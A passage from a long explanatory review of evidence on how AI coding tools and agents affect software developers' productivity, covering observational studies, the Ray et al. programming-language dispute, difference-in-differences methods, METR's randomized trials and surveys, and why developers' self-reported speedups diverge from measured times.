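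Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes in output at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so or never did. This comparison gives the effect of the tools if output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. To support that assumption, they point out that security and legal approval takes much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

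| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. These figures are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools, which may be why they are smaller than most estimates for individual users.

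Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks teams closed once the code was in use and the larger projects they completed. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. If tasks had grown larger, the task count would understate the gain, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. The average predicted time did not change.

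They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Jellyfish, discussing an earlier version of the research, suggests other reasons, such as companies directing AI at low-risk maintenance instead of the features customers want, or engineers spending the time they save on more testing. Jellyfish has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for finding such problems, but its explanations are plausible and would also leave the number of finished projects unchanged.

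A rise in finished work of up to 12% is also consistent with Brooks's arithmetic. If agents made coding 30% faster and coding took 30% of the total time, firms would finish about 7% more work. This is only an illustration, because Chen and Stratton measured how much code people wrote, not how fast they wrote it. Their study cannot distinguish a 7% gain from no gain, so it is good evidence against a large gain in finished work but weak evidence against a modest one.

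### Whether other developers can maintain the code

A gain in speed could also disappear later if code written with AI is harder for other people to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, new participants were each randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. If AI had made the code harder to change, participants who received solutions written with AI should have needed more time than those who received the others.

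In the second phase of Borg and colleagues' study, developers did not need significantly more time, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly either. The study scored quality with CodeHealth, which rates code from 1 to 10 based on patterns known to make it hard to understand. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, the lead researcher's employer, but the result does not depend on that score, because completion time did not differ significantly either. In the first phase, people with AI took 30.7% less time at the median, but that phase was observational, so the figure is weaker evidence than the comparison in the second.

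The design is good because it measures the burden on the people who would bear it. But its scope is narrow. Everyone worked on the same application, and each solution went through only one round of changes, whereas the damage from poor code may build up over many. The experiment also ran in late 2024, before coding agents became common. A developer who accepts suggestions one at a time probably understands the result better than one who asks an agent for the whole feature.

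The evidence on agents is less comforting, though only observational. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) covers 441 software projects, some of which contained written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards. Agents raised commits by 28–38% whether or not a project had such instructions. Among the projects that the paper calls agent-first, cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. The paper acknowledges that teams that write instructions may be more careful in general. But complexity rose in both groups, and if that slows later changes, it will offset part of the increase in commits.

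### A lasting limit or a delay

Both large studies find that the gain shrinks between code and finished software, but this does not show that it will stay small. In the GitHub data, releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, as one would expect if features take months to reach a release, and the main estimates stop 30 weeks after adoption. Many projects also publish on a fixed schedule. A team that puts three times as many features into each monthly release still publishes twelve releases a year. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how much each release contained, so the gain may look smaller for releases than for commits partly because they counted releases, and not because of a bottleneck.

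Bottlenecks can also ease. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer and reached that goal only in the tenth month. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Most of the extra code was merged, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

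This is a counterexample to the idea that human review sets a fixed ceiling. But the limit eased partly because people looked less closely, since the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The researchers had no data on failures in use or maintainability, so they could not tell whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. They also counted pull requests, which come earlier than the finished projects that Chen and Stratton counted.

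MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks too. Their data offer some support, because each generation of tools has helped with later stages than the one before. But the GitHub records end in March 2026 and cover people who adopted agents during 2025, so they provide little evidence about the stronger agents released since.

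Researchers could follow the extra code to learn whether finished work is only delayed or faces a lasting limit. If pull requests rise by 23% and finished work by no more than 12%, then each year more than a month's normal output of pull requests does not lead to more finished tasks. That code may be waiting for review, or teams may have discarded it, split it into smaller pieces or put it into larger tasks. If the problem is a delay, the backlog will stop growing and finished work will eventually rise by about as much as code, whereas under a lasting limit the backlog will keep growing or teams will discard more and more of it. Researchers could tell which is happening from the age of unmerged pull requests and the share that teams abandon, both of which companies already record.

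Researchers could test whether review is the bottleneck by randomly assigning teams to a coding agent, an AI reviewer, both or neither, and counting finished work for at least a year. They would measure the size of releases as well as their number, and include software used only inside the company. If review is the limit, the coding agent alone should add little finished work, while the two tools together should add much more than the sum of their separate effects. If the gain is only delayed, teams with only the coding agent should catch up. The trial would be expensive, because detecting the extra gain from combining the tools takes about four times as many teams as detecting a single tool's effect of the same size.

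## Comparing users with non-users without an experiment

Demirer and colleagues, and Chen and Stratton, estimated the effect of AI tools without deciding who used them. Earlier researchers had the same limitation when they compared programmers in good and bad offices, or software projects in different programming languages. Their results influenced employers and language designers, but factors other than the office or the language could have produced them.

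### Offices and the people who work in them

In the 1980s the consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran the Coding War Games. McConnell's 5.6:1 ratio and Prechelt's 1.9:1 ratio both come from this contest. The 166 developers in that data set came from 35 organisations and worked in their usual offices. Organisations entered people in pairs, and the partners worked without communicating.

Colleagues tended to perform at a similar level, although they had not worked together. DeMarco and Lister concluded that something about the organisation mattered, and they pointed to the office. In her book *Quiet*, which Farnam Street (2012) excerpts, Susan Cain reports that more than 600 developers from 92 companies had taken part in the games. Of the best performers, 62% called their workspace acceptably private, against 19% of the worst, and 38% said people often interrupted them needlessly, against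 76% of the worst.

But the company that gives colleagues their office also chose to hire them. Suppose offices have no effect, strong programmers finish the assignment in 4 hours and weak ones take 8. If 70% of the programmers at companies with quiet offices are strong, against 30% at companies with noisy ones, the averages will be 5.2 and 6.8 hours. People in noisy offices will take 31% longer on average, and two colleagues will tend to get similar results, just as if noise had slowed them down.

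DeMarco and Lister conceded this in their 1987 book *Peopleware*. They argued that an employer need not care whether a good office improves people's work or attracts better people, because the employer benefits either way. That holds for an employer competing to hire, although the industry as a whole gains nothing if good offices only attract talent. It doesn't hold for an employer who moves existing staff into quieter rooms and expects them to speed up. A company that buys an AI tool for its current developers has the same reason to care about the difference.

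### Programming languages and bugs on GitHub

In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues published *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*. They counted the bug-fixing commits among about 1.5 million commits to 729 popular projects in 17 languages. After using a regression to adjust for each project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers, they found that 11 languages differed from the average. C++ had about 26% more bug-fixing commits and Clojure about 25% fewer. Many readers took this as proof that some kinds of language prevent mistakes.

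For *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues obtained the data and part of the code from Ray's team. They got mostly the same results for the 11 languages when they reran the analysis, but found several faults when they checked the data.

The most serious problem was in how Ray's team identified bug fixes. They searched commit messages for words such as "error", "fix" and "issue", and the search also matched parts of words. It counted as bug fixes a change to "infix" operators and a change that only replaced tabs with spaces. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to check 400 commits, with three people judging each one. The developers rejected 36% of the supposed bug fixes, and found bug fixes in 11% of the commits the search had not flagged.

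Mistakes like these make real differences look smaller if they are equally common everywhere. Suppose the search labels 40% of commits as bug fixes in one language and 30% in another, a ratio of 1.33. With the error rates above, the true shares would be about 32% and 27%, a ratio of 1.20. But the error rates varied between projects. In one collection of PHP examples, about 80% of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, against 10% in a more carefully run project. Contributors to another project wrote that they "closed" issues instead of fixing them, so the search missed many of their fixes. A comparison of languages could therefore reflect differences in how people word their commit messages.

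The data also contained 27,450 duplicated commits, largely because 18 of the projects were versions of bitcoin. About 20% of the projects' commits were missing, including 80% of those in Perl. Of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript, 25 contained none, because files of translated text also use the ending ".ts". V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's browser, is mostly written in C++, but the data had 2,907 JavaScript commits for it and 23 in C and C++. The JavaScript was mostly tests for faults in the missing C++ code, so the analysis counted C++ faults as JavaScript faults.

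The last fault was statistical. With 16 tests at the 5% level and no real differences, there is a 56% chance of at least one significant result. Berger and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, to a threshold of 1%. After all their corrections only four languages still differed significantly from the average:

| Language | Bug-fixing commits in the 2014 study | After the corrections |
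|---|---|---|
| C++ | 26% more | 17% more |
| Ruby | 14% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Haskell | 21% fewer | 11% fewer |
| Clojure | 25% fewer | 14% fewer |

Berger and colleagues are too dismissive when they call the remaining effects exceedingly small on the grounds that the predicted ranges for individual C++ and Clojure projects mostly overlap. After the corrections, a C++ project is still predicted to have about 36% more bug fixes than a similar Clojure project, which would matter a great deal if the language caused it. The ranges overlap because projects also differ for many reasons besides language.

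### The original team's rebuttal

In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) answered that the new analysis had largely confirmed theirs. They had already corrected the TypeScript error in a 2017 version of their paper, which reported nine significant languages. They considered the Bonferroni correction too strict. Under a milder correction, the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, seven of the nine languages remained significant at the 5% level, and PHP and Python narrowly missed. They also rechecked 12 of the commits that Berger's developers had rejected and judged 10 of them to be bug fixes.

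In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (Berger, Maj and colleagues, 2019), the critics replied that the two corrections disagreed about only one language, Ruby. That is true at the critics' 1% threshold, but at the 5% threshold that Ray and colleagues used, the corrections disagree about C and Objective-C instead, so the dispute was partly about the threshold. Failing the stricter test also does not show that a language is average.

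The critics have the better case on the bug labels. Of the 197 commits checked, they published all 71 whose labels were rejected, and they agreed with their developers about 65 of those. Even if Ray and colleagues were right about the 10 they disputed, the error rate would be 31%. The critics also answered the argument that duplicates made up less than 2% of the data. They were 9% of the C++ commits and almost 15% of the Scala commits, so they could distort a comparison between languages.

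Neither analysis could separate the effect of a language from the effect of the people who choose it, and correcting the labels and duplicates in the data would not have changed that. Ray and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in their 2017 abstract, where they suggested that certain personality types might prefer certain languages, but they also wrote in that paper that functional languages "are better than" procedural ones. Of 30 citations that discussed the results, Berger and colleagues counted 26 that described the language as a cause.

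### How researchers now build a comparison

Studies of AI tools can usually observe the same people or projects before and after adoption, which is an advantage over studies of programming languages. Difference-in-differences takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group. This removes lasting differences between the groups, such as skill, and anything that affects both equally, such as holidays. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as the comparison group's.

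Suppose adopters go from 20 commits a month to 30, while the comparison group goes from 40 to 48. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the tool, adopters would have reached 24, so the tool raised their output by 25%. If both would have grown by the same number of commits, adopters would have reached 28, so the tool raised their output by only 7%. We can't tell from these figures which assumption is right. Both give the same answer when the groups start at the same level, which is one reason to choose a comparison group whose starting output is close to the adopters'.

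Researchers match each adopter with non-adopters who looked similar beforehand, often using a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given history would adopt the tool. Matching assumes that once the recorded histories are alike, nothing unrecorded affects both adoption and output. But two developers may have identical records for six months, and then one gets approval for a large new project and installs an AI tool to cope with it. Her output would have risen anyway, but the comparison attributes the whole rise to the tool. Economists call such adoption endogenous, and Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, warns that it is common with AI.

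An event study estimates the difference between the groups separately for each month before and after adoption. If the groups were already drifting apart, the estimates for the months before adoption should show it. The method assumes that people began using the tool on the recorded date and that nothing else relevant happened at that time. A new project that starts at the same time as adoption breaks the second assumption, and flat trends in the earlier months would not reveal it.

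When users adopt the tool at different dates, the traditional regression also uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If the tool is still raising the early adopters' output, the regression subtracts that growth from the later adopters' gains, and the estimate comes out too low. Newer methods fit a model only to months without the tool, predict what each adopter would have produced without it, and subtract that prediction from actual output.

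### Three studies of AI tools

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI. They applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 GitHub developers and estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in the United States. They compared each developer's output in quarters with more and less AI-written code, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given quarter, and estimated that AI had increased commits by 3.6%. Experienced developers accounted for the gain, and early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

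The comparison removes lasting differences between developers but not changes in their circumstances. A busy project may increase both AI use and commits, making the estimate too high. A developer who is learning unfamiliar tools may use more AI while committing less, making it too low. If the classifier's mistakes are random, they also push the estimate towards zero by mixing heavy and light users. The first version of the paper (2025) put the effect at 2.4%, so the estimate depends noticeably on the details of the analysis.

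*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that contained a configuration file for Cursor, and dated adoption from the first commit to that file. For each project, the study looked for three others in the same main language with a similar propensity score, based on six months of activity and the project's earlier history, which gave 1,380 comparison projects. It followed both groups until August 2025, using the newer kind of difference-in-differences.

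| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Average change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | 3% more | No |
| Lines added per month | 29% more | Yes |
| Warnings from a code-checking program | 30% more | Yes |
| Code complexity | 42% more | Yes |

The average gains in output were concentrated in the first two months. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and lines added nearly quadrupled at first. After two months, neither was significantly higher than in the comparison projects, but warnings and complexity stayed higher. Much of that increase came with the added code. In a separate model that held project size constant, adopting Cursor still raised complexity by 9%.

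He et al. propose that complex code slows later work, and found that projects with rising complexity added fewer lines afterwards. But by their own estimates, complexity would have to at least triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so they think many developers probably lost interest and stopped using it. They support this by showing that output stayed higher in months when people edited the Cursor configuration file. This is weak evidence, because people tend to edit configuration files in months when they are working on the project anyway.

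A third possible explanation is that developers tend to add the file when they begin a burst of work. Output would then jump and return to normal even if Cursor did nothing. The dating method adds to the jump, because the adoption month always contains at least one commit, while a comparison project's month may contain none. He and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, when they kept only months with at least ten commits, so the empty months cannot explain all of it. The lasting rise in complexity is harder to attribute to a temporary burst, though a burst does leave more code behind.

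Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago also studied Cursor, looking at organisations that use it. LeadDev reports that merged pull requests rose by 39% with Cursor's agent, and that the share of changes people later undid did not rise significantly. This estimate compares 24 organisations with only 8 others, so one unusual organisation among the 8 can change it a lot. If one of the 8 halved its pull requests for unrelated reasons and all 8 counted equally, a true effect of 30% would look like 39%.

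Sarkar also found that nearly two thirds of developers' first messages asked the agent to implement code. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, more experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan first, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. Sarkar and Daniotti's team therefore both suggest that experience helps people use AI, whereas less experienced developers gained more in the three company trials of GitHub Copilot. Experience may help with agents in a way it did not with autocomplete. But Daniotti and colleagues' data include plenty of autocomplete, so the disagreement may also come from which developers chose to use AI, which the company trials addressed by assigning access at random.

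### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 3.6%, 29% and 39% measure different things. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that commits rise by 3.6% when AI writes 29% of the code. If the effect grew in proportion, AI writing all of it would raise commits by about 12%, a rough extrapolation that would explain part of the gap between the estimates. Sarkar studied organisations that had access to a coding agent, and a company that pays for one has reason to encourage its staff to use it. In the study by He and colleagues, the only evidence of use was that somebody had added a file to a project, which one enthusiast among several contributors could have done.

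The output measures differ too. He and colleagues estimate 3% for commits and 29% for lines of code, the measure that increases most easily. Their commit estimate is close to that of Daniotti and colleagues and far below Sarkar's 39%, which counts pull requests. Pull requests can multiply if people submit smaller changes.

The comparison groups also used AI to different degrees. He and colleagues found signs of other AI tools in 382 of their 806 Cursor projects, and many comparison projects probably used some too. They therefore estimated what Cursor added to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied a similar design to coding agents and found large early gains only in projects with no visible earlier AI tool. A study of people new to AI will tend to find larger gains than a study of people switching between AI tools.

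These reasons are enough to explain the spread without any bias, but confounding could explain some of it, and the amount of confounding may differ between studies.

### What a reader should check

A reader can first check whether users and non-users were already drifting apart before adoption. He et al. compared the groups from six months to two months before, leaving out the last month because developers may have tried Cursor before adding the file that marks adoption. None of their five measures showed a significant difference between the groups. The width of the intervals also matters, because a test on noisy data can miss a difference even when the groups were drifting apart.

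A placebo tool without AI, like Docker in Demirer and colleagues' study, can show whether activity rises when people set up new tools, which data from the months before adoption cannot show. The Cursor study by He and colleagues could have included the same analysis for projects that added a configuration file for, say, a program that tidies code layout. If commits also jumped by half in the first month, the jump would be due to when people set up new tools rather than to Cursor.

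The strongest check on an observational estimate is a randomized estimate for the same kind of tool. For autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues' observational estimates were 11% more pull requests and 36% more commits. The pull request estimate lies inside the company trials' interval of 6% to 46%, and the commit estimate lies just outside their interval of −6% to 33%. The two methods roughly agree on the size of the effect, but neither is precise enough to expose a moderate bias in the other. The check is harder to make for agents because METR considers the estimate from its own later trial unreliable.

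Finally, a reader should ask whether outsiders can examine the data. The data from He and colleagues are public. Sarkar relied on records of what developers typed to a commercial product, and companies have good reasons not to release such records. Berger and colleagues could find the mislabelled bug fixes and the copies of bitcoin only because Ray and colleagues had kept their files and handed them over. Even so, finding the faults took about five months of one person's work, and Berger's team could not repeat two of the study's four analyses because the code was missing.

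## What programmers report about their own speed

Researchers who cannot run a trial or obtain a company's records can still ask programmers how much a tool helps them. The review by Wittig and colleagues found that the answers tend to be more favourable than measurements of the same kind of work. This is partly because researchers often ask one question and treat the answer as if it answered a different one.

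### Liking a tool, remembering time and imagining the alternative

In trials of time-sharing in the 1960s, staff watched the programmers and reconciled their observations with the programmers' own time logs. This was expensive, and many later experimenters used only the times participants recorded themselves. In both cases, researchers wanted to know how long a task took. People who study AI tools often ask instead whether developers like the tool, or how long their work would have taken without it. Only the second answer, compared with the time the work took with the tool, is a claim about uplift.

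How much developers like a tool is a poor guide to the time it saves them. At the bank BNY Mellon, Chen and colleagues found many satisfied developers who reported small time savings from Copilot, and more than 100 neutral or dissatisfied developers who said it saved them at least two hours a week. Wittig and colleagues noticed a similar split in the literature, where results about developers' productivity were mostly positive but five of the eight results about the quality of the tools themselves were negative, usually because people complained of wrong code.

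How much programmers like AI tools can also change quickly. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a three-week randomized trial at a large software company, in which some engineers used Copilot for the first time and others went without. Among the new users, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5, while their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so the rise can't be attributed to Copilot. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have concluded that Copilot made engineers more confident.

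People are better at reporting how long they worked. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues checked developers' own times against screen recordings of the same tasks. AI added 24% to the time according to the developers' records and 25% according to the recordings. This shows that the records were not biased in AI's favour, but it does not prove that each entry was accurate, because developers who left out a tenth of their time in both conditions would produce the same ratio.

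Developers have to imagine how long a task would have taken without the tool, and a vague question lets them answer an easier one instead. *Evolving with AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had increased their productivity, but only 56.5% said that they spent less time coding. At least a quarter therefore meant something other than faster coding. In logs, AI users' monthly typing grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. That doesn't confirm the survey answers, because people who type more may not be achieving more, and the users had chosen to use AI.

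### What developers and experts believed about the 2025 trial

METR's trial is useful here because it lets researchers compare developers' forecasts for each task with the measured times. Experts in economics and machine learning also forecast the overall result while the trial was running. They had a description of the developers and projects, and METR offered them up to $50, or $100 in some cases, for accurate forecasts. After the trial, developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

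| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, before each task | 24% less |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After the trial, the developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. They overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

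The wording of the question doesn't explain this, because Becker and colleagues told developers to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 1 if it had made no difference and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. By contrast, the scale Chen and colleagues gave BNY Mellon's developers began at "no time savings", so developers whom Copilot had slowed down could not report it.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also had some sense of which tasks suited AI best. But they misjudged AI's average effect, which is what most surveys ask about.

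### Why they misjudged it

The recorded times were sound, so developers probably misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 minutes without it, a developer who believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand.

Developers may overestimate the time AI saves because work that takes less effort seems to take less time. One developer in the trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. But a third noticed no difference in effort, so the evidence is thin. Becker and colleagues asked developers to rate the effort of each task from 1 to 5, and ratings of this kind could test the idea. If it is right, the largest overestimates of time saved should be on the tasks that felt easiest for their length.

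Chance may matter as much. Judging by the standard error of METR's result, the unexplained variation in the logarithms of task times had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Suppose AI makes every task take 19% longer, and a developer does eight tasks with AI and eight without. Even with perfect records and an adjustment for each task's difficulty, the AI tasks would look faster about three times in ten. One developer's experience is therefore weak evidence, and someone who expects AI to help has little reason to change their mind. METR's developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% on average, and after the study they still estimated a 20% reduction.

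People can also underestimate a tool. In the 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues, participants estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, while those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the contrast with METR's trial to task complexity, arguing that AI exceeds expectations on small, well-defined tasks and disappoints in large projects. A simpler explanation that also fits both results is that participants may have been reporting a general opinion of AI. In the Copilot trial, people who had never used the tool also estimated 35%, which suggests that the estimates from Copilot's users may not have reflected their experience with it either. The measured effect was 56% less time in the Copilot trial and 19% more in METR's, while the participants' estimates differed much less.

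A mistaken belief that AI saves time hides the slowdown and may also cause part of it. METR's developers were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. A developer who cared only about speed and knew that AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it, yet 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Either they still misjudged its effect or they valued something other than speed, such as ease.

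### Speed uplift and value uplift

A developer can accurately report how much faster AI made her without measuring how much more useful work she delivered. Suppose an engineer spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, which AI does not affect. She spends the other four building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand. That week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a speed uplift of 3.9. If nobody needed the dashboard, she delivered 36 hours' worth of useful work instead of the 40 she would have delivered without AI, a value uplift of 0.9.

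In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it take little time or effort. METR's Thomas Kwa gives examples from its staff, such as diagramming the dependencies between all the tasks in a project and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

The note on task choice distinguishes between measuring speed on the tasks people would have done before AI and measuring it on the tasks they choose now that they have it. In its example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours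 without AI, a speed uplift of 1.5. The note assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which means the engineer needs some of both. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

The gap widens as the time savings grow. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the results are:

| Measure of uplift | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
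|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time for the new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Value uplift lies between the two speed measures when people divide their time to produce the most value. Speedup on the old tasks omits the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while speedup on the new tasks overstates that benefit because they include work that nobody would have done by hand. This relationship assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in METR's trial did not. It also doesn't hold for an engineer who builds the useless dashboard, because her value uplift falls below both speed measures.

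A survey respondent thinking back over the past month will naturally think of the new tasks. Their answer will then probably exceed the value uplift, even if all the task times they remember and imagine are correct.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked them one question about speed and three about value. One value question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

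The median answer in METR's survey was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value. It also worded two of the value questions so that the answers should roughly match, but they differed noticeably. Wording alone can therefore change the reported gain from 40% to 100%.

Asked in the same words about each year, the median survey respondent put value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting in the same months, when they were working more slowly with AI. The survey covered a wider range of people, and some of them may have gained a lot by then, but the similar figures are not evidence that they did.

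METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which implies that other respondents would also have given lower answers if they had thought as hard about the trial.

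Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts. A low response rate can bias the results if people with strong views are more likely to answer. Suppose METR emails 1,000 people, and AI has made 200 of them three times as productive and the other 800 only 1.2 times as productive. If ten people from each group reply, the response rate is 2% and the average answer is 2.1x, although the true average is 1.56x. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which probably drew in some people who had no strong opinion.

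METR also looked for contradictions between answers and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many. This catches careless respondents, but not those who consistently report a doubling that they wrongly believe happened. As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which seems consistent with large gains. METR treats this as weak evidence because employers receive most of the value of faster work and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated salary.

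### Checking claims against the work itself

METR reviewed the seven respondents who answered at least 10x on two or more value questions. Two had done public work with AI that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought "speed" described the gain better than "value". The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

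This is a good reason to discount answers of 10x but a weaker reason to doubt the median, because the most extreme answers to any survey are the most likely to contain large errors. Much valuable work is also invisible to outsiders, and METR could inspect the output of only two people.

Researchers can also use records of the work, instead of programmers' answers, to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used the transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code to estimate that the tool had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by factors of about 1.5 to 13. Epoch AI had language models judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each pull request that 41 core contributors had merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours'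 worth of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Both methods remove the respondent's optimism, but they measure the new tasks, including any that were hardly worth doing, so METR and Epoch AI treat their results as upper bounds.

### How surveys can be made more useful

Despite these problems, METR argues that surveys are worth running. They are cheap, can cover many kinds of work, and are easy for AI companies to run on their own staff, as Anthropic did in March 2026, when the median answer was 4x. A trial costs far more, and its cost rises as AI improves because participants need more and more extra time for the tasks they do without it. Researchers can also use surveys to ask about things that are hard to measure, such as which kinds of work people no longer do themselves.

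Better questions remove some of the errors. A good question names the period, states what the tools are being compared with, and lets respondents report a loss. It also asks about value, since respondents otherwise tend to think of speed. METR recommends asking managers or a company's productivity researchers, who may judge more soberly than the people using the tools. But managers have biases too. A manager who has promised to double the team's output has a reason to believe it has doubled, and may be relying on the same inflated pull request counts as everyone else.

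METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. If someone overstates the gain by half every year, the error cancels when researchers compare one year with the next, so the trend can be accurate even though each estimate is too high. Repeated surveys also let researchers compare the 2.5x that people forecast for 2027 with what they report that year. Asking people in 2026 to recall 2025 is not a substitute, because their memories may have shifted to match what they now believe.

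Only measured times from similar people using similar tools can correct the size of the reported speedup. Participants in METR's 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error would reduce the survey's median of 3x to about 2x. Participants in the Copilot trial guessed 35%. If that means 1.35 times the speed, they understated theirs by a factor of about 1.7, and the same error would raise the median to about 5x. A company could instead time a random sample of its respondents' tasks, randomly choosing which ones allow AI, and use the measured error to adjust everyone's answers. But those respondents would have to do some of their work without AI, and many developers now refuse.

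## When developers will not work without AI

Researchers testing a tool need people who will do some of their work without it. Such people are easy to find while the tool is new and people are used to working without it. Once people depend on it, those who would lose the most by giving it up are the most likely to refuse, so researchers end up measuring its effect on the people and tasks for which it matters least. METR had this problem when it repeated its 2025 trial.

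### METR's second trial

METR began the new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported data from 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, who completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it, then recorded how long it took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

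The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The gap between the two groups is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The change since the first trial, which found that AI increased task time by 19%, is harder to attribute to chance. If the two trials are independent, the change is a little over twice its standard error. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and they may have differed from the ten who did. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

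### Missing developers and missing tasks

More developers than before told METR that they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but wrote, "I really like using AI". METR concluded from interviews and surveys that developers were reluctant mainly because they now expected more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed.

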